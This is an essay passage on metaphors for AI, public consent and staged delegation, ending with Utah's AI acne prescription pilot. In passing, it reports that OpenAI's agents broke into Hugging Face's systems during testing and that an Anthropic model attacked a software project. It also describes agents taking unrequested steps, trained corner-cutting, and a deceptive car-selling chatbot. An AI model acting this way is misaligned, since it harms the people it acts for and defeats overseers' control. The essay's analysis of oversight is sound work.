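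Some replacements also lose information. A reader of Hackaday's *How To Talk To A Machine Without Anthropomorphising It* complained that most of them are either wrong or too general to keep the original meaning. "Undesirable output" covers an invented court case, a rude reply and a correct answer in the wrong language. A lawyer has to look up each cited case to catch invented ones, but she wouldn't know to do that from the phrase. "False statement" would avoid this loss because it is just as plain and much more precise.

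"Goal" is harder to replace. Suppose developers train a program to reach the exit of a maze, and every training maze has its exit in the top right corner. In a new maze with the exit at the bottom, the program goes to the top right corner and stays there. "Success condition" is the wrong term for what the program actually heads for, because its success condition was reaching the exit, and anyone who relies on the program needs a word for the former.

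Making people the subject of every sentence can also mislead. "OpenAI's staff used agents to break into Hugging Face" implies that the staff chose the target, which they apparently did not.

Others prefer to keep the familiar words. Deroy (2023), in *The Ethics of Terminology*, examines the legal, psychological and other reasons why institutions still write "trustworthy AI" in official documents despite heavy criticism. Saßmannshausen and Wagener (2026), in *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI*, put the logical sign for "not" before familiar words, so "¬thinking" means thinking unlike a person's. Readers can still connect the text with other research, and the sign reminds them of the difference. But it only rules out a human-like process and doesn't explain what the system will do, which a manager needs to know.

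### Human assumptions behind plain words

Researchers can give up human-like words and still design and test AI as if it were a person. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, began by counting words. They scored 158,847 summaries of computer-science papers from 2023 and 2024 with the pronoun method that Cheng and colleagues used on metaphors. The share with at least one human-like sentence rose from 34 to 40 percent in those two years, and among papers about language models it reached 48 percent. They then looked for the assumptions behind the words, and found one at each of five stages of work on language models:

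| Stage | Human-like assumption | An alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Methods that suit people also suit models. | Give the model text as raw bytes, or let it reason in numbers instead of sentences. |
| Making models safe | A model should reason about human values. | Specify what each role allows and keep the output within those limits. |
| Testing | Exams for people measure a model's ability. | Test what models find hard, such as rare tasks and small changes in wording. |
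| Explaining behaviour | Human-like output comes from a human-like intention. | Look at the training that produced the output. |
| Everyday use | Using a model is like talking to a person. | Offer forms, suggested inputs and guided steps. |

The assumption about testing affects delegation most directly. Exams for people test what people find hard, so an office that picks software by its exam results is assuming that the same things are hard for software. Ibrahim and Cheng cite evidence that models' performance depends on how common a task was in their training data and how a question is worded. A buyer could therefore ask the same question in several ways and include some unusual cases.

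A chat window encourages people to write as they would to a colleague who shares their background knowledge, although models often respond better to structured requests. For everyday use, *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (Cheng and Murthy, 2026) therefore proposes designing interfaces around a range of less human-like metaphors. An office could replace an "Ask me anything" box with a form that lists the jobs the system does well. The weak results for changes in wording are no reason to expect such a form to fail, because it changes what users do as well as what they read.

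Ibrahim and Cheng credit human-like thinking with advances such as having models work through problems step by step, and they don't want to abolish it. Some of their examples are debatable. They regard splitting text into word pieces as a human-like method, but software usually chooses the pieces by how often they occur, and people don't read "strawberry" as "str", "aw" and "berry". Having models reason in numbers would also make delegated tasks harder to supervise. Overseers can read the steps a model writes down, although that record is incomplete, but they can't read a list of numbers.

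### Chatbots as characters

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) suggests talking about chatbots the way we talk about characters in a play. Someone who says that Othello is jealous doesn't mean that the actor is. Before a conversation starts, developers give the network a text, hidden from the user, that describes a helpful assistant. The network then continues the conversation as such a character plausibly would. People can predict what the character will do from its beliefs and goals, as the intentional stance recommends, without attributing beliefs or goals to the network. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) notes that this allows writers to use human terms "with a degree of impunity".

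Shanahan and colleagues compare the chatbot to an improviser more than to an actor with a script, because it does not settle on one character in advance. They illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A person thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chatbot can give answers that are consistent with one another without having picked any object. If the player gives up and asks for the object, then has the software generate that last answer again, the chatbot may name a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well. (A system that first writes notes the user cannot see could fix on an object there.)

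They also use the idea to work out why a chatbot has said something false. A chatbot that is making things up will give different answers when the user regenerates the reply several times, while one playing an honest character with outdated information will repeat the same mistake. For example, a model trained before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup may keep naming France as the champion.

A chatbot that plays a deceiver may also be consistent within one conversation, but what it says will depend on what the listener knows. Shanahan and colleagues imagine one that sells overpriced cars. It misleads a buyer who knows only a car's mileage about its age, and a buyer who knows only the age about the mileage, so a person who plays both buyers can catch it.

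Repeating a question takes little effort, but the results are easy to misread. Suppose a chatbot has no information about a deadline and picks at random from ten plausible dates. The chance that five tries all give the same date is (1/10)<sup>4</sup>, or 1 in 10,000, so five identical answers practically rule out a random guess. The date could still be wrong, because outdated information would also produce five identical answers, and an office that trusted every repeated answer would send it out.

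One later result fits the role-play account well but does not favour it over the comparison with people. When Anthropic replayed its model's attack on a real software project, a warning at the start prevented most of the attacks and a warning halfway through prevented very few. If the model was playing a part, the early warning changed the part, while the late one came after the earlier text had established it. A person committed to a plan may also ignore a late warning.

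Describing a chatbot as playing a role doesn't make it safe to trust with an email account. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a user who has sent real money to a fraudster would find little comfort in learning that the chatbot was only playing a role. Once a character can act, they say, the difference between pretending to act for itself and really doing so starts to look "a little moot".

They also wrote mainly about networks trained only to continue text. They were unsure how further training affects the comparison, and thought the distinction between the network and its characters might start to break down. Today's assistants and agents have had a great deal of further training, much of which rewards finishing the task. If that training has produced a habit of cutting corners, the habit may appear in every character, and a supervisor who blames each lapse on the current role will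 miss the pattern.

### Models as libraries and markets

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) groups large models with writing, print and internet search, which give people access to what others have recorded, and argues that it is a mistake to see the models mainly as intelligent agents. When a chatbot helps someone with a cover letter, it draws on what it learned from thousands of earlier applicants' letters. The paper also compares large models to markets and bureaucracies, which reduce more information than anyone could absorb to something people can use. For example, a baker can tell from the price of wheat that it has become scarce without knowing why.

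Such summaries leave things out, sometimes disastrously. Farrell and colleagues give the example of central banks that followed a few key figures and paid little attention to the housing market before the 2008 financial crisis. They expect large models to be most accurate in situations common in their training data and least accurate in rare or new ones. This suggests handing over common cases and keeping unusual ones. They also expect society to need new institutions around AI, as it needed editors and libel law for print and deposit insurance for banks.

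*AI as Social Technology*, a 2026 essay by Farrell and Shalizi for the Knight First Amendment Institute, applies the comparison to government offices. Officials often have to weigh aims that can't be measured on the same scale. During the Depression, for example, an American relief agency had to choose between helping the unemployed immediately and reviving the economy. Software can maximise a score, but somebody has to make the political decision of how much each aim counts toward it.

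People also adapt to whatever summary is in use. In nineteenth-century Chicago, the owners of grain elevators mixed just enough good grain into poor grain to sell the mix under a better grade, at the farmers' expense. Farrell and Shalizi expect junior officials to do something similar if their seniors judge them by AI-written reports, because the juniors can influence the documents the AI draws on.

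Agents fit this account less well than chatbots do. Farrell and colleagues compare language models to library catalogues, which don't take actions as agents do. They accepted that future systems might be more like agents and treated them as a separate subject. Developers have since built agents out of the same language models, so the two subjects are hard to separate. Training has also changed. Ibrahim and Cheng credit significant recent advances to methods that reward a model for correct solutions, and a model can learn things this way that were not common in its training text. How often something appears in that text is therefore probably a better guide to how a model writes letters than to how it does mathematics.

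### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They contrast this view with utopian and dystopian visions, which tend to treat AI as "akin to a separate species". The word "normal" caused some confusion, and they explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that they did not mean mundane or predictable.

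Their main prediction is about how quickly people will adopt AI. Narayanan's slides *AI as Normal Technology*, based on the essay, separate invention, innovation and diffusion. A large language model is an invention, and a code editor built on it is an innovation. Diffusion begins when people start using the product and continues as they adapt their work to it. A better model speeds up only the beginning of this process. In areas where mistakes are dangerous, according to the slides, adoption lags decades behind what the technology can do.

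An office that accepts this view will try a product on its own work and expand its use gradually. It will not hand over a job just because a model did well on a test, since tests of models do not show whether a product is useful. For catastrophic risks, *AI as Normal Technology* recommends resilience, the ability to withstand failures and recover from them. An office could do this by keeping enough trained staff to take the work back.

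Narayanan and Kapoor are expanding the essay into a book planned for 2027. *At a glance* lists what they have published in the meantime, including essays that apply the idea to legal services and software engineering, and research on the gap between what agents can do and how reliably they do it.

Some critics object to the label "normal technology" more than to the analysis. A reviewer in Jotwell, where legal scholars recommend one another's work, predicts that people will misinterpret the phrase and adds that the argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk for educators, Watters (2026) rejects the label for its rhetoric. A school board could easily take "normal" to mean that it no longer has a choice about adopting AI, although comparing AI with electricity does not imply that every classroom needs a chatbot.

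More seriously, slow adoption protects people only from harms that depend on adoption. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing them, so how slowly other organisations were adopting AI made no difference. Organisations can also adopt AI without anyone deciding to. Saßmannshausen and Wagener note that AI now arrives through software updates and default settings, so an office may find that its email program has started drafting replies.

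### Answering a public agency's letters

Suppose a housing-benefit office receives 1,000 letters a week and lets an AI agent read them, look up the files and send replies. A widow asks how long she has to report her husband's death. The agent sends a kind reply giving her 90 days, but the rule allows only 30. The manager will investigate different things next depending on how she thinks of the agent.

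| Description | What she would look for | What she could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Bender and Inie's vocabulary | Who chose the system, and who answers for its letters | Steps the agent took that nobody asked for |
| A character in a role | Replies that change with a letter's tone or with instructions slipped into it | Faults that appear in every role |
| A cultural technology | Mistakes in unusual cases | Harmful actions, such as altering a file |
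| A normal technology | A slow complaints procedure, or staff with no time to check | A sudden fault that affects every reply on the same day |
| Ibrahim and Cheng's alternatives | Different answers to the same question in different words | Correct replies that claimants misunderstand |

A manager who thinks in terms of roles might send in the widow's question twice, once politely and once angrily, and compare the deadlines in the replies. One who uses Bender and Inie's vocabulary would write "the office gave her the wrong deadline", which makes clear who has to correct the mistake. But that sentence could also hide that no official knew about the letter.

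Thinking of the agent as a cultural technology suggests giving it the routine letters and leaving the unusual ones to staff. Suppose 950 of the week's letters are routine and the agent answers 98 percent of them correctly, while 50 are unusual and it answers only 60 percent of those correctly. It makes 19 mistakes on the routine letters and 20 on the unusual ones. Its overall success rate of 96.1 percent doesn't show that a twentieth of the letters account for about half of the mistakes. If staff answer the 50 unusual letters and get 90 percent of them right, the weekly total falls from 39 mistakes to 24.

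That works only if someone can tell which letters are unusual. Farrell and Shalizi warn that a model may give no sign that it is handling something unfamiliar. If the agent does the sorting and passes on only half of the unusual letters, the total will be between 31 and 32 mistakes.

The manager can use more than one description. Shanahan and colleagues recommend moving freely between metaphors, and several of the checks in the table take little effort. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) proposes the term "agentic tool" as a compromise. It describes a system that can pursue specified goals with some independence, while its objectives and limits remain grounded in human design and use. The term reminds the office to watch what the agent does by itself and to accept responsibility for it. But it also implies that the agent's objectives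 are still the ones people gave it, which the manager would need to check.

### Whether any of this improves delegation

Researchers have hardly tested how these descriptions affect delegation. Inie and colleagues came closest with an experiment that used wording similar to the replacement vocabulary, but they asked people which product they would trust and did not have them hand over any work. Chen and colleagues' video about language models as tools, which resembles the normal-technology view in some ways, made almost no difference to reliance. The accounts of AI as a role-player and as a cultural technology do not seem to have been tested even indirectly. The evidence that Ibrahim and Cheng collect is mostly about how well models perform, not what people entrust to them.

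A good test would measure which tasks people keep as well as how many. In the benefits office, a description that makes staff more suspicious of AI in general might lead them to take back 50 letters at random. That would prevent less than one mistake a week if staff handle routine letters as well as the agent does. Taking back the 50 unusual letters instead would prevent 15. An experiment that measured only how much people delegated would give the same result in both cases.

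## Whether democratic decisions about AI need clearer concepts first

The manager in the benefits office can use whichever description of AI helps her catch mistakes, but the widow who received the wrong deadline had no say in the matter. When a public body hands work to AI, it acts for people who picture AI in very different ways, some of them badly wrong. Several writers have concluded that the public needs a clearer idea of what AI is to govern it well.

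### The argument for clarifying first

In its strongest form the argument has four steps:

1. A public body should hand decisions to AI only with the public's consent.
2. People can consent only if they know roughly what they are giving power to.
3. The ideas of AI that most people now have are misleading.
4. So the public has to get clearer ideas of AI before it decides what to hand over.

Different writers defend different steps of the argument. *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, from the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, says that how AI agents evolve "shouldn't be decided only by labs". The reason given in Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* is that ethical problems as ordinary people see them "risk being overlooked for the sake of market competition and profit". Both support giving the public a say, which is a weaker demand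 than requiring its consent to each use. An essay in Tech Policy Press addresses the need for knowledge, reporting that people in two public forums accepted various uses of chatbots "as long as they're properly informed".

The philosopher Moti Mizrahi defends the last two steps in the Los Angeles Times. He thinks companies deliberately make chatbots seem like people so that users defer to what is really "a statistical prediction engine". To use AI wisely, he writes, "we need to break our reflex to treat it like a person". In *The AI Consciousness Trap with Dr. Anil Seth*, Troy (2026) argues that remembering the difference between a product and a person "is where self-government begins", and that people who mistake the product for a person are easier to persuade and less inclined to regulate it.

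Neither writer asks governments to wait. Mizrahi wants regulators to make companies disclose human-like features such as a scripted personality, and to do that regulators would almost certainly have to decide something about AI before the public had changed its mind.

The argument depends on what it means to know "roughly" what AI is. If it means knowing that a chatbot is a company's product, that it can act on instructions and that it is sometimes wrong, most adults could learn enough in an evening. Many already know it, since Cheng and colleagues' participants could be realistic about AI's faults whichever metaphor they chose. If it means knowing whether the system understands or feels anything, nobody can consent, because the experts don't agree either. The argument needs both of its claims to be true on the same reading, but the claim about consent is plausible only on the first, and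 the claim that people are too confused to decide is much stronger on the second.

### What people need to know in order to consent

Scientists still disagree about how general anaesthetics make people unconscious. Patients can still consent to them without knowing how they work, because a doctor can tell them how often things go wrong, what the alternatives are and who will monitor them.

A city that asked its residents whether an AI agent should answer housing-benefit letters could give them similar information. Residents would want to know how often the agent is right compared with the staff, on unusual letters as well as routine ones. They would also want to know what the agent costs, how a claimant can challenge a wrong reply, and who pays if a wrong reply causes harm.

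The chance to challenge a reply can matter as much as accuracy. In the earlier example, the agent made 39 mistakes a week. If each mistake costs a claimant $500, claimants lose $19,500 a week. If half of the affected claimants notice, appeal and get their money back, the loss falls to $9,750, the same as if the agent made half as many mistakes.

People's ideas of AI still matter here. A claimant who believes that computers are always right will not appeal, so the appeal procedure will not protect her. The accuracy figures cover only what somebody has measured, so residents who have seen them must still guess whether the agent might alter a file, or whether next year's version will behave like this year's. It would help them to know that agents sometimes take steps nobody asked for, and that a company can replace the model behind a product. These facts concern how agents behave and what companies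 do, so people can accept them without agreeing on what AI is.

To decide how to treat an AI system that might be able to suffer, a city would need some view of that possibility. Figures on how well the system answers letters would not help with this decision.

### Forty citizens in Lausanne

Citizens' assemblies offer some evidence about how far people can get without settled concepts. Their organisers choose members of the public partly by lot, inform them about a subject and ask them for recommendations. In November 2025, the AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held one with the University of Geneva, and the centre described it in *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026).

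The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen people in French-speaking Switzerland. Of these, 734 filled in a questionnaire and 177 offered to give up two weekends. The organisers then used a weighted draw to pick 40, so that the group would resemble the population in age, sex, education and political views.

On the first day Marcel Salathé, a professor at the centre, explained the history of AI, how it works and what data, computing power and energy it needs. Two Swiss parliamentarians discussed regulation and digital sovereignty. More expert talks followed on the second day, with time for questions. The members then sorted their concerns into eight groups, reduced these to five issues, and spent the second weekend drafting objectives and proposals.

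They agreed on 20 proposals. These included a federal office for AI, a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for work made by people, an independent body to audit ethical practice, and a task force against cybercrime. None of them depends on a theory of AI. The label, for instance, requires a way to prove that a person wrote a text, but it does not require deciding whether machines understand what they write.

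At the end, the members did express a view of AI, urging people in the report's introductory message to avoid humanising it. They also asked for limits on what AI systems may decide by themselves, under the motto "AI, good servant, bad master". A servant is a person, so the motto humanises AI a little, but the request, like closer monitoring of OpenAI's agents, makes sense whether people see AI as human-like or as mere machinery.

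It is harder to say whether the members judged soundly. In an exit survey, 39 of them rated the centre's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11 on average and said their view of AI had become more favourable. But only about 2.5 percent of the people who got a letter had volunteered, and the centre that ran the event also supplied its main lecturer. One proposal asks for lasting public funding of AI research and gives EPFL as its first example. The members may well have been right about research, and universities were already the most trusted institutions in the questionnaire, but the members might have asked for something else if another institution had hosted the event.

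The lectures may also have changed little. Before the assembly met, 70 percent of questionnaire respondents already wanted public authorities to regulate AI strictly. A comparison with similar people who did not attend would show what the four days added. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes such a comparison, between 202 Americans who discussed proposals from Colorado's AI law in October 2025 and a control group of 273.

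### Judging agents without agreeing on what they are

Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a forum on AI agents that the same lab ran the following month. The forum brought together 503 people from the United States and India, and six companies took part, including Meta and Microsoft. Participants talked in small groups online, questioned experts, and received briefing materials that academics and nonprofits had checked for balance.

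Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses if the user's privacy was protected and the agent had to ask before completing an action. This is a sensible way to match checks to harm, and it resembles the delegation rule. They also preferred agents that ask users about cultural norms rather than guess. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

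Companies that sell agents benefit from the conclusion that people will accept agents with an approval button, so it is useful that people elsewhere reached a similar one. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) reports on a jury of 24 people that an Irish patients' organisation convened from September to December 2024. The jury's 25 recommendations rested on the belief that AI in healthcare "should always work alongside humans". The agreement between panels suggests that groups with different teachers can reach usable and fairly stable conclusions, though it does not prove those conclusions right, since all the panels may have started with the same caution.

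Participants in the Stanford forum also saw a need for better public understanding of agents. This is a reason to clarify the concepts, but it is weak evidence that clarification must come before democratic decisions, because the participants had just formed reasonable preferences without it.

### Who would write the official description

A government that wanted to give the public a clearer concept of AI would have to choose between conflicting views of what AI is or teach that nobody knows. In October 2026, Troy reports, the neuroscientists Anil Seth and Giulio Tononi and the philosopher Ned Block argued in *Nature* that today's AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be. Anthropic acknowledges the possibility of consciousness in the document it uses to train its Claude models. Some legislators are already prepared to choose one view, as the Ohio bill declaring AI nonsentient shows.

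Even people who try to describe AI neutrally have to choose their words. Stanford's lab describes agents as systems "designed to reason, plan, and act on behalf of users". Bender and Inie, who want writers to avoid metaphors of thinking, would presumably object to the first two verbs. Mizrahi's "statistical prediction engine" avoids those verbs but omits that agents act, which is what an official supervising them most needs to know. If the public replaced the human picture of AI with Mizrahi's, people would be better protected against a flattering chatbot, but they would be less prepared for an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face.

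Most of the people offering descriptions have something to gain from them. Companies sell more of a product that seems like a companion, according to Mizrahi, and Seth told Troy that talk of machine minds helps keep the AI bubble inflated. Critics have books and newsletters to promote, and striking warnings attract readers. These interests don't make either side wrong, but they give an assembly reason to hear several descriptions and compare what each would lead people to expect, as the table for the benefits office did, before making any of them official.

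### Deciding before everyone agrees

Another objection is that time spent clarifying concepts favours whoever deploys AI first. The Collective Intelligence Project warns that "choices about autonomy, oversight, and accountability are being made by default". Making those choices democratically can be slow. In Ireland, RTÉ reported that a parliamentary committee on AI had asked for a citizens' assembly in its first interim report. The committee was still recommending one in its second interim report in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If the benefits office had switched on its agent at the start of a six-month debate about the nature of AI, the agent would have sent about 1,000 wrong replies by the end.

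Banning such uses until the debate is over, as defenders of clarification might propose, would also be a decision about AI. A ban would leave claimants with slower replies, or patients without a cheaper treatment, and the public would have to adopt it before having the clearer concepts that these defenders say should come first.

A better reply is the weaker claim that clarification should accompany each decision, rather than come first, and deal with the mistakes that could change it. Residents voting on the benefits agent need to know whether it can send letters that no official has read, but they can safely disagree about whether it understands grief. The Swiss assembly worked much like this, with a general lecture on the first day and narrower questions as the proposals developed.

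Some evidence suggests that people with different experience of AI can move closer together as they deliberate. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) reports on an earlier forum about chatbots, run with Meta, in which about 60 percent of participants had used ChatGPT. Where users and non-users differed, the non-users were generally more cautious, and the gaps generally narrowed as both groups changed their minds. The groups may have converged without their views becoming more accurate, but if differences in familiarity made joint decisions impossible, we would expect the gaps to have stayed open.

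Even the weaker view would require officials to find out which mistaken beliefs people hold about a particular system, correct them before the vote, and do so again when the system changes. It also allows people to refuse for reasons unrelated to mistaken beliefs.

### What people would keep for themselves

People may want to keep a task because they think AI would do it badly, or because they value doing it themselves. In the delegation rule, doubts about competence lower *p*, the chance of success, while valuing the work raises *H*, what a person gets by keeping the task. The two reasons call for different responses, because good test results can reduce doubts about competence but don't change how much people value doing the task.

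Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, looked at both. Between April and July 2026 they surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Each person considered nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, and said how much of the task an AI system should do if it could do all of it. The researchers scored the answers from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount). Travel came highest and mental health lowest:

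| Area | Average score | AI should do none of it | AI should do all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 18.7% | 17.0% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 31.8% | 10.0% |

Weizenbaum wanted to keep some tasks from machines however well they did them, and the answers about mental health only partly support his view. Nearly a third ruled AI out, but 68 percent gave it at least a small part. Some of the tasks were mild, such as keeping a journal.

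Trust was by far the best predictor of how much people would hand over. With other factors held constant, each extra point of trust in the AI agent, on a five-point scale, went with 0.47 points more delegation. Each extra point of worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling, also on a five-point scale, went with 0.08 points less. Concern about privacy made no separate difference.

These findings do not establish that competence matters six times as much as the value of the task. Wheeler and colleagues asked how much people trusted an agent "to complete this task for you", which is close to asking whether they would hand it over. Trust may also include confidence in the company's motives. And someone can value writing her own condolence letters without fearing that her life would be duller if she stopped. The researchers asked people who wanted little or no automation to choose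 from reasons such as the seriousness of a mistake, the need for empathy and enjoyment of the task. A tally of the answers would have been the most direct evidence, but they do not report one.

Wheeler and colleagues sorted 2,156 descriptions of how AI should work, all from people who wanted some help from it. In 66 percent, people asked the AI to assist or work alongside them, and in 48 percent they asked it to carry out the task itself. Some asked for both. One person wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". The researchers call this preference bounded autonomy: AI does much of the work while people keep the final say. However, only 9 percent of the descriptions explicitly reserved a right to review, approve or override. Others may have taken such a right for granted, or not thought about it.

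These were hypothetical questions about people's own lives, and 62 percent of the sample had a positive attitude to AI. A person can give up the pleasure of planning her holiday without affecting anyone else, but a city that lets AI decide benefit claims makes that choice for everyone, including people who would want a human official even if the official made more mistakes.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

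Utah has been trying out a way to hand over a public responsibility in stages. On 5 October 2026 a New York company, Nolla Health, began offering prescriptions there that its AI writes. Patients scan their faces with an app and enter their medical history, and the AI scores the acne and picks one of eight creams or gels. The state set aside its rule that only a licensed person may prescribe. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), doctors check the AI's work less closely as the number of patients grows:

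| Patients | What doctors check | When |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Every prescription | Before it goes to a pharmacy |
| Next 400 | The AI's prescriptions | In a weekly review after they have gone out |
| All later patients | At least 10 percent of prescriptions | Once a month |

Accounts differ on some details. KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* says the samples in the last stage are weekly, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that they are monthly. According to the state's page, two doctors, not one, must also approve each prescription in the first stage.

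The company can move on to the next stage only if the AI and the doctors agree at least 95 percent of the time and the AI has missed no "hard stops", which are conditions such as pregnancy or severe acne that rule a patient out. If a severe reaction or a critical failure occurs, the company must report it within 24 hours and return to full review by doctors.

The order of the stages makes sense whatever AI is. An early check is more useful than a later one because it can catch a mistake and also give the state information about every patient still to come. But the results are limited evidence. If the AI's true rate of agreement with doctors were 93 percent, it would still have a 29 percent chance of reaching 95 percent on 100 prescriptions. A dangerous error that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 61 percent chance of not occurring among the first 500. Agreement also doesn't guarantee that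 the AI is right, since a busy doctor who sees its choice first may just accept it.

Later checks find problems slowly. If the AI wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month and 10 were wrong, checking a random tenth would miss all 10 about 35 percent of the time. The chance of missing every error for three such months would be about 4 percent. A delay of that length may be acceptable for acne creams, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, but it would not be for a drug that can stop someone's heart.

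### What the scheme settles

Utah's agreement settles several questions that people often tie to the nature of AI. It limits what the AI may prescribe and to whom. Patients can reach a human doctor at any hour, free of charge, and they keep their right to sue. The company must carry insurance for harm the AI causes or be able to pay for it itself. Every prescription carries a licensed doctor's name, so nobody has to decide whether software can be responsible. But in the later stages, the named doctor may never have seen the prescription and could be blamed for a mistake that only the company could have prevented.

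As a general rule, the state is also less willing to allow a pilot when a wrong answer would do more harm or the harm would be harder to undo. Officials can apply that rule to a person, a program or a new kind of scalpel.

The scheme cannot determine how much risk is worth taking for cheaper and quicker care. Nolla's app costs about $5 a month and its custom-mixed medicines about $50, while a visit to a dermatologist typically costs $150 to $300. KDXU repeats the company's figures of a 61-day average wait and 11 counties with no dermatologist. For a patient in one of those counties, *H* may be close to zero, and a cream from an AI that is sometimes wrong may be a clear improvement. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, thinks AI that practises medicine alone should meet the same high standards as people, and doubts that it can. Better measurements would narrow this disagreement,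 but someone would still have to decide whether to compare the AI with a good dermatologist or with none.

The idea of stages also doesn't determine how long each should last. In an earlier pilot, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions that doctors have already written. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says doctors there were to check 250 patients' renewals in advance and another 1,000 afterwards, well over twice as many as for acne. Yet the state says that starting a treatment carries more clinical responsibility than renewing one. The difference is defensible because acne creams are milder than many drugs for chronic conditions, but other officials could have judged the potential harm differently.

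### Who gets to decide

The Doctronic pilot also began with a dispute over who should have a say. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the January agreement only after it was made. It strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that public bodies such as the board are legally expected to deliberate in open meetings, and said it looked forward to involving the board more. The state kept the pilot but dropped two drugs. It also made the test for moving on stricter, requiring 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines instead of 250 in total.

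In this dispute, people could learn more about what Utah had handed over to AI from the published agreement than from any slogan about what AI is. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* gives the pilot's principle as "doctor, not device", meaning that automation should support human judgement, not replace it. In the pilot's second phase, however, the AI may send renewals straight to the pharmacist.

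Nolla met the licensing board before getting approval, and a doctor the board chose oversees the reviews. That is an improvement, though the board represents professional standards, not patients as a whole. Utah's voters have consented only indirectly, through the legislature that created the AI office in 2024 and receives its yearly report. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the office's director, Zach Boyd, says the pilot lets Utah "assess as a state whether we think it could be beneficial". The office invites public comments, but a panel like the Swiss one could tell it what patients would accept after studying the evidence.

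The need for such a panel will grow if the pilot goes well. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, hopes one day to treat patients from the age of 13, and the company is exploring birth control. A good record with adults' acne would be some evidence of how the AI might treat teenagers' acne, but much weaker evidence of how it might handle hormones. Officials would have to judge how well success at one task predicts success at another, and if they reason as people did in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, they will base that judgment on how hard each task would be for a doctor. If each new use had a separate trial, starting again with full review, they would not have to rely on that guess.
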